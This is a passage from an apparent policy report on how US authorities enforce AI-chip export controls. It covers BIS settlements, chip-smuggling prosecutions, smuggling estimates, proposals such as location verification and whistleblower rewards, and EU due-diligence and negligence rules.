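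BIS based the 11 charges of knowledge on what Lambda's managers had known and done. The chief executive and other senior staff had read in the press that Huawei Japan was on the Entity List. They looked into the legal consequences mainly by reading news reports and press releases and checking whether competitors were still selling to Huawei Japan. Lambda told BIS that a former employee had emailed the agency for clarification in 2019, but it could not produce the email, and apparently nobody followed up after the employee left. In September 2024 Lambda found out that one of its competitors had dropped Huawei Japan as a customer following the listing, but it waited until April 2025 to ask a lawyer about the restrictions.

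BIS had used a similar comparison against Seagate. *Seagate Fined $300M for Illegally Shipping Hard Drives to Huawei* recounts that the company kept selling to Huawei after its only two competitors had stopped. A competitor's withdrawal is a reason to check the law but does not prove a violation, since the competitor may have been cautious or sold different products. A withdrawal counts for more against Lambda, which had been looking to competitors for guidance.

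Lambda had no written export procedures, no trained staff, and nobody responsible for compliance. According to Legal 500, these failings and the delay in getting legal advice raised the penalty. BIS did not charge them as violations. The delay also helped show what Lambda's managers knew, so the same lapse could both support a charge and increase the fine.

Lambda will pay nothing if it complies with the settlement and commits no further violation within a year. It has to put at least two people in charge of export compliance, have them trained within three months and complete an audit within nine months. Lambda had reported itself to BIS in July 2025, which probably helps explain why it can avoid payment despite 66 charges, while Container Manufacturing had 30 days to pay $1 million for ten charges.

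### Companies that misread the rules

The two largest settlements of 2026 concern companies that thought, or claimed to think, that their products were outside BIS's jurisdiction.

In September 2020, BIS sent Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, a letter saying it needed a license for certain sales to SMIC. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List that December. According to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*, the company then sent partly built machines from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished and tested them before sending them to China. Applied Materials argued that this work was a "substantial transformation", so the machines were no longer American. BIS replied that the phrase appears nowhere in the EAR and is not the test.

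BIS fined Applied Materials the maximum, twice the value of the goods, for 56 illegal or attempted shipments. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026) says BIS cited evidence of active evasion, and Mondaq mentions internal messages about the urgent need to get the Korean route working. But Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action. A company that acts on a convenient but mistaken legal theory can owe the maximum civil fine, while prosecutors may struggle to prove that it knew its conduct was illegal.

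Bosch looks more like plain carelessness. In August 2020, BIS extended the foreign direct product rules to more goods for Huawei. A Bosch compliance employee in Germany wrongly told the company's sensor business that the change did not affect it. He or she had confused the rule on American content, with its 25 percent limit, with the rule on products made using American technology. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) traces how the sensor business relied on that email for four years despite repeated warnings:

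- In September 2020 a packaging supplier wrote that Bosch should assume it could not send products the supplier had worked on to Huawei. When Bosch sent a vague assurance, the supplier repeated the warning, and nobody at Bosch acted on it.
- The same month, an American colleague sent the business detailed questions about its production equipment. A senior manager answered that the products weren't affected and that he or she was looking for "every minute I can spare the team" during the chip shortage.
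- From 2021 to 2024, employees signed certificates promising not to supply companies with a "footnote 1 designation". They later explained that they hadn't understood that Huawei was one of those companies.
- In June 2023 a possible new supplier explained the rule and pointed to Seagate's $300 million penalty. The sensor business's managing director concluded that the supplier was unsuitable.

For most of this period, Bosch had more than 400,000 staff but only one employee who worked mainly on American export controls. BIS found that the sensor business "did not conduct appropriate diligence", but all 109 charges are for unlicensed exports, not for that failure. The rule required knowledge that Huawei was a party to the sale, which Bosch had because Huawei was its customer. Bosch could violate the rule without knowing that the sensors were subject to the EAR.

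Bosch paid a fine of $36,184,680, half the value of its $72,369,361 in illegal sales. That is the top of the starting range for a company that reports itself and whose case is not "egregious", so BIS apparently did not treat even four years of ignored warnings as egregious. The Justice Department declined to prosecute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) calls this the first decision of its kind.

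BIS also punishes transfers within one country, the category it relies on when a data center starts serving a restricted customer. In January 2026 the German engineering company Exyte agreed to pay $1.5 million because its Shanghai subsidiary had caused a transfer of more than 800 items to a SMIC company in Beijing, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*. Because that case involved flowmeters and other equipment that went to a listed company, it doesn't settle whether renting out chips that stay where they are is also a transfer.

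### Prosecutions over AI chips

The criminal cases do involve AI chips. In the table, only the guilty pleas in Operation Gatekeeper establish wrongdoing. The rest are accusations that the defendants may contest.

| Case | What prosecutors allege or the defendant admitted | Charges | Stage and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | Two people sent tens of millions of dollars of AI chips to China, including Nvidia H100s, using freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Violating the Export Control Reform Act | Charged, August 2025 |
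| Florida case | Four people exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips; agents stopped shipments of ten servers with H100s and of 50 H200s | Conspiracy, export violations, smuggling and money laundering, in varying combinations | Indicted, November 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas: Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global | They exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips | Smuggling and unlawful export activities | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
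| Operation Gatekeeper: two other men | They helped a network that relabeled Nvidia chips and hid their destination | Conspiracy to violate export law (one man); conspiracy to smuggle (the other) | Charged, December 2025 |
| *United States v. Liaw*, New York | Three people conspired to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia | Conspiracy to export unlawfully | Indicted, March 2026 |

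The Justice Department said in its December 2025 announcement of Operation Gatekeeper that Hsu and Hao Global falsified shipping papers between October 2024 and May 2025 to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Investigators traced more than $50 million in funding for the scheme to China. The court had scheduled Hsu's sentencing for February 2026, and he faced up to ten years in prison.

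Prosecutors charged the other two men over what they described as a related scheme. They alleged that the network bought chips through straw purchasers, who claimed the customers were in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "Sandkyan". One of the men allegedly helped find inspectors and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

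If that account is true, somebody sold the network its chips because they believed a false story. The sellers might have noticed some of the red flags that BIS published in May 2025, though most of the sales took place before then. In its announcement, the Justice Department treated the false story as evidence against the buyers and did not accuse the sellers of checking too little.

The Florida case bears more directly on a seller's duties. One of the four defendants ran an electronics business in Alabama, and prosecutors alleged that he supplied chips to the others for illegal export. The others allegedly used a company called Janford Realtor, which had never handled a property sale. Prosecutors alleged that the seller took part in the conspiracy. They did not rest the case on his failure to notice a red flag, although an estate agent's order for AI chips is an obvious one.

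BIS's annual report lists only three defendants in the Super Micro case, not the company itself: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded Super Micro, a large American server maker, and was a senior executive and board member. Mondaq stresses that the indictment is an allegation, not a conviction. Each defendant could face up to 20 years in prison.

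The alleged sales are more than 15 times as large as those in Hsu's case. If prosecutors prove that a board member helped arrange them, the case will show that an insider can defeat a company's checks, which is a different problem from checks that are too weak to catch an outsider. It still wouldn't settle whether other employees should have noticed anything, because a conspiracy charge doesn't depend on that.

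### Megaspeed

The Commerce and Justice departments suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips. They described their investigation in a joint statement on November 17, 2026, after criticism that the government had not restricted the company's access to American technology. According to MeriTalk's summary, Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 its agents visited a site with Singaporean officials and interviewed a Megaspeed executive. The same month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own list of companies it will not sell to. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

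The departments promised to act against any criminal conduct, but MeriTalk reports no charge against Megaspeed or Nvidia. The investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law, and Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed does not prove that its earlier checks were poor. Two days before the departments' statement, Senator Maria Cantwell argued in a letter that Commerce had delayed restrictions despite repeated national security warnings. The departments replied, in effect, that they had been investigating for two years.

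A civil case against a seller would raise the questions the settlements have not answered. For sales before Singapore's license requirement began in November 2026, BIS would have to look at who ultimately owned the buyer, who would use the chips and, for end-use controls, what the seller knew.

### Penalty totals for 2024 and 2025

BIS reports its results by both calendar year and fiscal year. Fiscal 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025, overlapping calendar 2025 by nine months, so adding the two totals would count many cases twice.

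| | Calendar 2024 | Calendar 2025 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $10 million | $108 million | $108.1 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million | $170.8 million |
| Total | $16 million | $324 million | $278.8 million |

BIS reports an 18-fold increase between the two calendar years, although its rounded figures give about 20-fold. Indictments grew much less, from 112 to 162.

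Cadence's $95.3 million penalty made up 88 percent of the civil penalties in fiscal 2025, and the other 52 actions together brought in less than $13 million. The criminal figures are an even weaker guide to chip enforcement, because the 65 convictions that BIS counted for fiscal 2025 include those of people who smuggled guns to Mexico, laundered money for Russian businesses or helped to export stolen cars. In 2026, Applied Materials and Bosch alone agreed to civil penalties of $288.7 million, well above the civil total for fiscal 2025, but neither case concerned an AI chip or a hidden customer.

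### Has careless checking alone ever been enough?

Apparently no one has yet been punished for failing to exercise due diligence in selling AI chips. BIS's list of administrative cases from November 2024 to September 2025 includes no sales of AI chips, nor do the later settlements described here. The people charged with smuggling such chips are accused of deliberate wrongdoing.

For other products, BIS has punished careless companies, but usually because they also shipped something without a required license. In the mildest example, the American chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries sent $17.1 million of wafers to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company on the Entity List, and said the cause was a data-entry error. BIS brought 74 charges of prohibited conduct and settled for $500,000, about 3 percent of the value of the goods. If the customer hadn't been on any list and no other license requirement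 had applied, the same error would not have led to an illegal shipment that BIS could charge.

The best counterexample is a single charge against Lambda. BIS keeps an Unverified List of foreign parties whose legitimacy it could not confirm, and exporters must obtain a signed statement from the buyer before certain sales to them. Lambda supplied software through a distributor to a marine laboratory at Sun Yat-sen University without that statement. BIS charged the omission as a violation, without needing to show that the laboratory had misused the software or that Lambda suspected misuse.

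That comes close to punishing a failure to check, but the rule specified which document Lambda needed and when. An AI chip seller that omits a required notice or laboratory certificate would be in a similar position, but one that asks a data center sensible questions and accepts answers with little detail would not. BIS has published no comparable case about the quality of an inquiry.

BIS also charges companies for bad records. In November 2024 it settled charges against M&M Wireless and three individuals involving 90 recordkeeping violations and four false or misleading statements about undervalued exports. It imposed a suspended three-year export ban and compulsory training. Because the case also involved false statements, it is a poor guide to how BIS would treat an honest company that had only lost its files.

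BIS may respond to carelessness with warnings, so the lack of fines doesn't prove that it tolerates carelessness. The agency sent 455 warning letters in fiscal 2025, more than eight for every administrative case it completed, and under its penalty guidelines a warning is a normal response to simple negligence. The annual report gives only the number of letters, so it doesn't show whether any went to AI chip sellers.

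The Remote Access Rule, which includes a presumption of knowledge, is also only weeks old. In earlier cases, Bosch settled almost six years after its first illegal shipment, and Applied Materials settled more than three years after its last. Under the general five-year limit, BIS has until November 2031 to seek a civil fine for the first sales made under the new rule.

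## How can poor diligence be detected and proved?

Suppose the distributor in Texas sells 64 servers to the trading company in Lisbon after asking almost no questions, and six months later the servers are running in Shenzhen. To penalize anyone, investigators have to notice that the servers have left Porto, trace them back to the sale, show what a defendant knew or ignored, and bring a case against someone an American court or agency can reach. If they succeeded half the time at each of the four steps, one diversion in 16 would end in a penalty.

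The government can work out the whole scheme and still have nobody it can punish. The distributor is easy to reach because it has an office and a bank account in Texas, but it may have known very little. The smugglers, who knew what they were doing, may be in Shenzhen, out of the government's reach.

### Where cases fail

Investigators can detect missing chips by comparing sales records with what they find on site. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a news report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, because some chips may have been in storage or in transit, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Even a complete count can be wrong, because auditors can be deceived. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants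 did this with substitute servers and transferred identification labels, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*.

Misuse is harder to notice when the chips never move. If the data center outside Porto rented all 512 chips to a Chinese company, an inspector would find every server in place. Only contracts, invoices and network records would show who the user was. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, claims that a model's published weights keep traces of the type of chip that trained it, and that four Chinese laboratories used Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) repeats the claim without an independent check. Even if DePue is right, the traces would show the type of chip but not its location, and Chinese companies could often rent such chips abroad lawfully.

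Tracing chips to a sale fails when the intermediary companies disappear. The researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor typically imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and sends them to China, after which the shell company disappears. If a server keeps its serial number, the manufacturer's records may identify the first buyer, but tracing later sales requires records from firms that no longer exist. Investigators can't expect much help in China, where selling these chips is not illegal, according to Epoch AI.

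To show what a defendant knew, investigators usually need its messages or a witness. Smugglers have to coordinate, and Gerut (2026) reports on the kind of messages they send in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. A seller that never wondered about its buyer leaves no such messages, but official warnings can partly make up for their absence. According to NYU Compliance and Enforcement, a legal blog, more than twenty American companies received letters naming over 600 foreign parties that kept supplying Russia, which arguably put the companies on notice of a high probability of diversion. In a civil case over a destination control, BIS does not have to prove knowledge.

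American authorities may be unable to reach a defendant abroad even if the evidence is good. American agents need the host country's consent to inspect a site or question a witness there, and many countries won't extradite someone for conduct that is legal under their own law. Foreign prosecutors sometimes pursue their own cases, such as Taiwan's against nine people over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips.

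Detecting and proving poor diligence takes time. In February 2026 David Peters, the head of BIS enforcement, asked Congress to extend the limit for bringing cases from five years to ten, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The extension would help in cases involving long chains of resale, but a company might have to defend a nine-year-old sale after the staff who made it had left.

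### BIS's inspectors

BIS uses end-use checks to find out whether a foreign buyer is genuine and whether goods are where they should be. It completed 1,840 of them in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, but only 54 took place before shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, more than 500 for each pre-shipment check. The remaining checks took place after the goods had left. They can reveal a diversion, but by then the chips may be in China.

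Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the checks. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts their number at 25. If all 25 served the whole year, each did about 65 checks, or more than one a week, alongside other work. The checks cover every kind of item BIS controls, and the agency doesn't say how many involved AI chips. BIS also detained 705 shipments and seized 232 that year.

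Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, an increase of 23 percent according to Morrison Foerster, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* says enforcement funding would rise from $122 million to $301 million, while Mondaq's article on the budget request gives about $255 million for enforcement. The plan includes:

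- about 290 more agents;
- at least 40 more officers abroad;
- 57 analysts;
- 38 engineers who could testify as expert witnesses.

More officers abroad would help BIS notice missing chips, and more analysts would help it trace them. Engineers would help most in cases about what a product can do. None of these staff would make it much easier to prove a careless seller's state of mind.

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that an agent brings in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines each year. Judging enforcement by fines is risky because it favors cases against solvent companies with good records over the search for a shell company that will never pay.

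### How many chips get through?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. Its central estimate is that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

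Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first starts from public accusations, mostly from indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers discounted these because some may be false and some chips may never have reached China. Then they scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody had detected. For illustration, if proven and probable cases came to 130,000:

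130,000 ÷ 0.25 = 520,000

130,000 ÷ 0.80 = 162,500

130,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,300,000

The three results assume that the authorities and journalists detect 25, 80 or 10 percent of smuggling. Epoch AI's median is about 25 percent, drawn partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives 10 to 60. No data on chip smuggling could show which rate is right, so the first estimate does little more than apply a guessed detection rate to a list of accusations.

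The second estimate multiplies the number of resellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it used ranges of 38 to 150 resellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per reseller. Typical values of 75 resellers and 1,600 chips each give a total of 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through resellers, which raises the total to about 146,000. If reporters missed a few very large resellers, the total could be very different.

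The resale method comes from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, later extended CNAS's work to 2025. The table uses the figures in Epoch AI's comparison, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

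| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses CNAS's estimate | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI offers limited reassurance because the three are not independent. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work, and Epoch AI took part of its model from CNAS, so an error in CNAS's assumptions about resellers would affect all three.

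Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could ordinary differences in how the two countries record trade, such as China counting Malaysian-made servers that arrived through another country. The research firm SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware converts this to 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, assuming the figure covers only the power the chips themselves draw. At the 10 kilowatts assumed earlier for an eight-chip server, it would be about 1.2 million. SemiAnalysis hasn't published enough of its method for outsiders to check the total.

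The diversion that researchers can document is worth far less than the estimates of total smuggling, which run to billions of dollars. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched open records and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the diversion. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS traced 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, to purchases by Chinese research institutions over about six months. C4ADS also found $13.4 million of chips moving through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2022 to 2025. An investigator who has to prove a particular sale starts from records like those C4ADS used, not from a statistical model.

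Epoch AI's figure for 2025 corresponds to about 35,000 eight-chip servers, compared with fewer than 2,000 end-use checks on goods of all kinds. The comparison is rough, because one visit to a data center can cover thousands of chips. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of accusations. If smuggling is that concentrated, BIS would do better to audit the largest buyers repeatedly than to spread its visits evenly. But large cases attract more reporters and prosecutors, so the list may overstate their share.

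### Penalties without proof of fault

BIS can restrict a company by putting it on the Entity List, which doesn't require proving a violation. BIS explains in the Federal Register that it needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on "specific and articulable facts", that the company is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote.

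BIS can also add a company to the list for obstructing an inspection, so a company can't protect itself just by keeping inspectors out. According to the Federal Register (2025), BIS listed the Indian company AR Sales partly for diverting goods to Russia and partly because its evasive behavior had prevented end-use checks or made them inaccurate.

On November 23, 2026, Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) says suppliers now need a license to send them anything covered by the EAR, and that applications face a presumption of denial. BIS cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips, but it didn't have to prove that any of them had done so.

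One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. It had lent money to Megaspeed's group, secured by a Malaysian subsidiary's business, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. In a civil case, BIS would have to set out what Apex did and let a judge hear Apex's defense before imposing a penalty. Here, Apex must contest a restriction already in place, by persuading the officials who imposed it or finding a court willing to review it.

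Chris McGuire, who formerly worked on export controls at the National Security Council, says the listing of Megaspeed has "ZERO effect", according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). He argues that BIS did not apply a special foreign direct product rule to the company, so foreign-made chips could still reach it unless another rule covers them. "ZERO effect" seems exaggerated for the most advanced chips, because the separate rule for advanced computing already brings many foreign-made chips under BIS's jurisdiction. His point is stronger for less powerful chips and other foreign equipment.

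The timing of Megaspeed's listing depended on policy as well as evidence. Commerce listed the company about two years after it began investigating it. Commerce had listed nobody since October 2025, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that in June the United States was holding off on listing the AI company DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, write that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, but House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department. A low standard of proof lets officials act quickly, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell why they acted or waited.

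Many denial orders, which bar a party from trade under the EAR, come only after proof of fault. BIS issued 29 in fiscal 2025 against parties already convicted of certain crimes. It can also issue a temporary order for up to 180 days, without first hearing from the party, if it can show that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. A temporary order therefore suits a case where a distributor is about to ship more servers to a suspected front company, but not one where the distributor's only known mistake was last year.

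Suppliers can act sooner than the government. Nvidia's "no-sell" decision on Megaspeed came 17 months before Commerce listed the company. A supplier can refuse a sale without evidence that would convince a court, and the refusal can stop the next shipment immediately. But the customer has no right to an explanation, and the supplier loses revenue whenever a thorough check finds a problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said publicly in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

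The United States also pressures foreign governments. Fortune (2025) reports that in March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he formed a task force to tighten the rules. Local customs officers and company registries can help investigators where American agents can't go.

None of these tools resolves the question Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked about Megaspeed: "Did Nvidia know their client?" An Entity listing takes away a seller's customer, but it doesn't establish whether the seller should have asked more questions or show other sellers how much checking is enough.

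### Proposals to improve detection and proof

Location verification would help investigators notice missing chips. In the version Grunewald describes, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets its answer within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away:

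(2 ms × 200 km/ms) ÷ 2 = 200 km

A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a signal from there. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply is weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because network congestion could also cause the delay.

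The method would have defeated the alleged label-swapping in the Super Micro case, since a new label doesn't change a chip's cryptographic identity. It could also link a chip to its first sale. But a disconnected chip can't respond, and older chips may lack the necessary feature. The method also doesn't show who is renting a chip that is where it should be.

The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would also make chip manufacturers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last of the required congressional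 leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense act. The bill is not yet law, because Congress still has to pass the defense act.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia weakened that objection a few days before the agreement by announcing that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. The reporting duty could affect sellers more. If a customer's chip stops responding and the manufacturer ignores it, the next sale to that customer looks like conscious disregard, and the failure to report would itself be a violation.

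Rewards for whistleblowers would help prove knowledge, the weakest part of cases about poor diligence. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in 2026, would give people who report violations 10 to 30 percent of the fines that BIS collects, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also forbid retaliation and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The House must also pass it before the present Congress ends in early January.

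An employee may be the only person who can say that a manager closed a file because she didn't want to know more. But the bill's reward depends on a fine, so an employee who reports that nobody checked the buyer gets nothing if the carelessness broke no rule or if the company is abroad and never pays. The bill's deadline would add work for investigators who already can't follow every lead, so they would need the extra staff for the bill to be effective.

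A chip registry would make tracing easier by recording each chip's serial number, owner and location, much as governments register cars. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for a related "Know Your Customer" scheme, under which the government would learn who uses the computing power. If every resale required an entry, investigators could see which owner last reported the chips and when. Smugglers would file false entries, so a registry needs location checks or audits to verify them. It would also contain valuable commercial information, and foreign owners would have little reason to report unless they needed more chips or repairs.

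Mandatory audits could find missing chips and undisclosed users, because an auditor can compare the hardware with the rental records. They are probably the best remedy for remote access, where location tracking doesn't help. Audits cost more than location tracking, and an auditor that the data center chooses and pays may not inspect thoroughly. Surprise visits and cryptographic checks of the chips would make it harder to stage an inspection. Congress could limit the duty to sites above a certain size, so that a university with 50 chips wouldn't need an auditor.

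A safe harbor like the one BIS proposed in 2004 would protect sellers from fines if they followed a list of steps. A distributor that skipped the steps would lose that protection, but to punish it under an end-use control, BIS would still have to prove knowledge.

Congress or BIS could close that gap by requiring a short version of the list for large chip sales. Failing to obtain a document would then be a violation in itself, as it was when Lambda Research failed to obtain the statement. BIS could fine a distributor that never asked who owned the Lisbon company, even if the servers were still in Porto and nobody could show what the distributor had suspected. Smugglers would forge some of the documents, and small sellers would have more paperwork. But this proposal would do more than the others to make poor diligence punishable by itself, because BIS would not have to prove knowledge.

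### More enforcement, less training

In *Mind the Gap*, published by the think tank CSIS, Powers (2026) argues that Commerce is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposes steps to keep compliance manageable. According to another CSIS analysis, penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Mondaq's article on the budget similarly criticizes BIS's plans for not mentioning better guidance for businesses or the backlog of license applications. It also cites reports that BIS told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants.

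The argument is strongest for mistakes like Container Manufacturing's first unlicensed shipments, which training or a quick answer from an official might have prevented. It is weaker for smugglers, who already understand the rules.

BIS doesn't appear to have answered CSIS directly, but its annual report differs from CSIS's account. The agency answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before, and says licensing officers worked with companies individually. Exporters could therefore still get some help, but the figures don't show whether the answers were useful, and inquiries could also have risen because the rules had become more confusing.

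## How do other jurisdictions set the standard?

Some governments punish careless exporters more directly than the United States does. In Britain, exporting controlled goods without a license is a crime even if the exporter made an honest mistake. But most of these laws concern sanctioned countries such as Russia, or weapons of mass destruction, so they seldom apply to a seller whose chips end up with a games company in Shenzhen.

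### The European Union's duty to notify

The European Union's export controls are in Regulation 2021/821, which applies directly in every member state. An exporter needs a license for the dual-use goods listed in Annex I, whatever it knows about the buyer. Article 4 is a catch-all for unlisted goods. An exporter that is "aware" that such goods are for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo, must notify its national authority, which then decides whether the sale needs a license.

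The regulation does not define "aware". In its 2024 guidance on surveillance equipment, the European Commission took the word to mean positive knowledge, so a mere possibility of misuse is not enough. That reading seems narrower than the EAR's definition of knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability.

Member states may go further and require a license when an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use. Two exporters with the same order and information may therefore face different rules, with one needing a license and the other, in a neighboring country, not needing one. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) publishes the national measures so that exporters can look them up.

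The catch-all may not cover ordinary use by the Chinese military. European leaders announced an arms embargo on China in a political declaration in 1989, but the regulation applies only to embargoes that rest on certain formal decisions. A German distributor has to notify the authorities if it knows its servers are for a Chinese nuclear weapons laboratory, but it can argue that it has no duty to notify them if it knows the Chinese army will use the servers to plan supply routes.

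### The crime of serious negligence

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1226* (2024) requires member states to write rules on violations of EU sanctions into their own law. Under Article 3(3), trading in goods in breach of sanctions must be a crime "also if committed with serious negligence", at least for military goods and for the dual-use items in Annexes I and IV of the export regulation. An AI server is covered if it is listed there, for example because of its encryption.

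The directive leaves the meaning of "serious negligence" to national law, read in light of the EU Court of Justice's decisions. In *Intertanko* (2008), a case about ship pollution, the court described serious negligence as a "patent breach" of a duty of care that the person could and should have met, given their knowledge, abilities and situation.

Suppose a distributor in Rotterdam sells 64 listed servers to a month-old company in Istanbul without asking any questions, and the company sends them to Moscow. A court could well find a patent breach, because selling servers is the distributor's profession. It would be less likely to convict a furniture shop that sold its one old server to the same buyer. In the United States, prosecutors would have to prove that the distributor acted willfully, though BIS could seek a civil fine without proving any fault.

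If the Istanbul company had sent the servers to Shenzhen instead, the directive would not normally apply, because the EU has no general sanctions against selling AI chips to China. The EU's negligence standard therefore does not cover the kind of diversion that the American chip controls are mainly meant to stop.

The directive sets minimum levels for each country's maximum penalties. For a person who trades in listed dual-use items, the maximum must be at least five years in prison. For a company, the maximum fine must be at least 5 percent of worldwide turnover or €40 million, depending on which method the country chooses. These minimums refer to offenses under Article 3(1), which covers intentional conduct, so a government could argue that it may set lower maximums for negligence.

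A company can also be liable if one of its leaders supervised a subordinate poorly and this allowed the subordinate to commit the crime for the company's benefit. This makes it harder for a company to argue in its defense that no senior manager knew what the sales staff were doing.

All member states except Denmark, which the directive does not bind, had until May 20, 2025, to change their laws. More than a dozen missed the deadline, and the Commission opened proceedings against them that July. *Implementing EU Sanctions Through Criminal Law* (2026) describes serious negligence as a new form of culpability in Slovak law, so judges in some countries have little experience applying it.

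The EU's sanctions on Russia also impose a due-diligence duty that doesn't depend on a violation. Since December 2024, companies that sell certain high-priority goods, including processors, outside the EU and a group of partner countries have had to assess the risk that the goods will reach Russia. They must document the assessment and adopt procedures to reduce the risk. A national authority could penalize a distributor that has no assessment even if none of its chips have been diverted. BIS imposes no equivalent duty for ordinary chip sales.

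### Britain's strict offense

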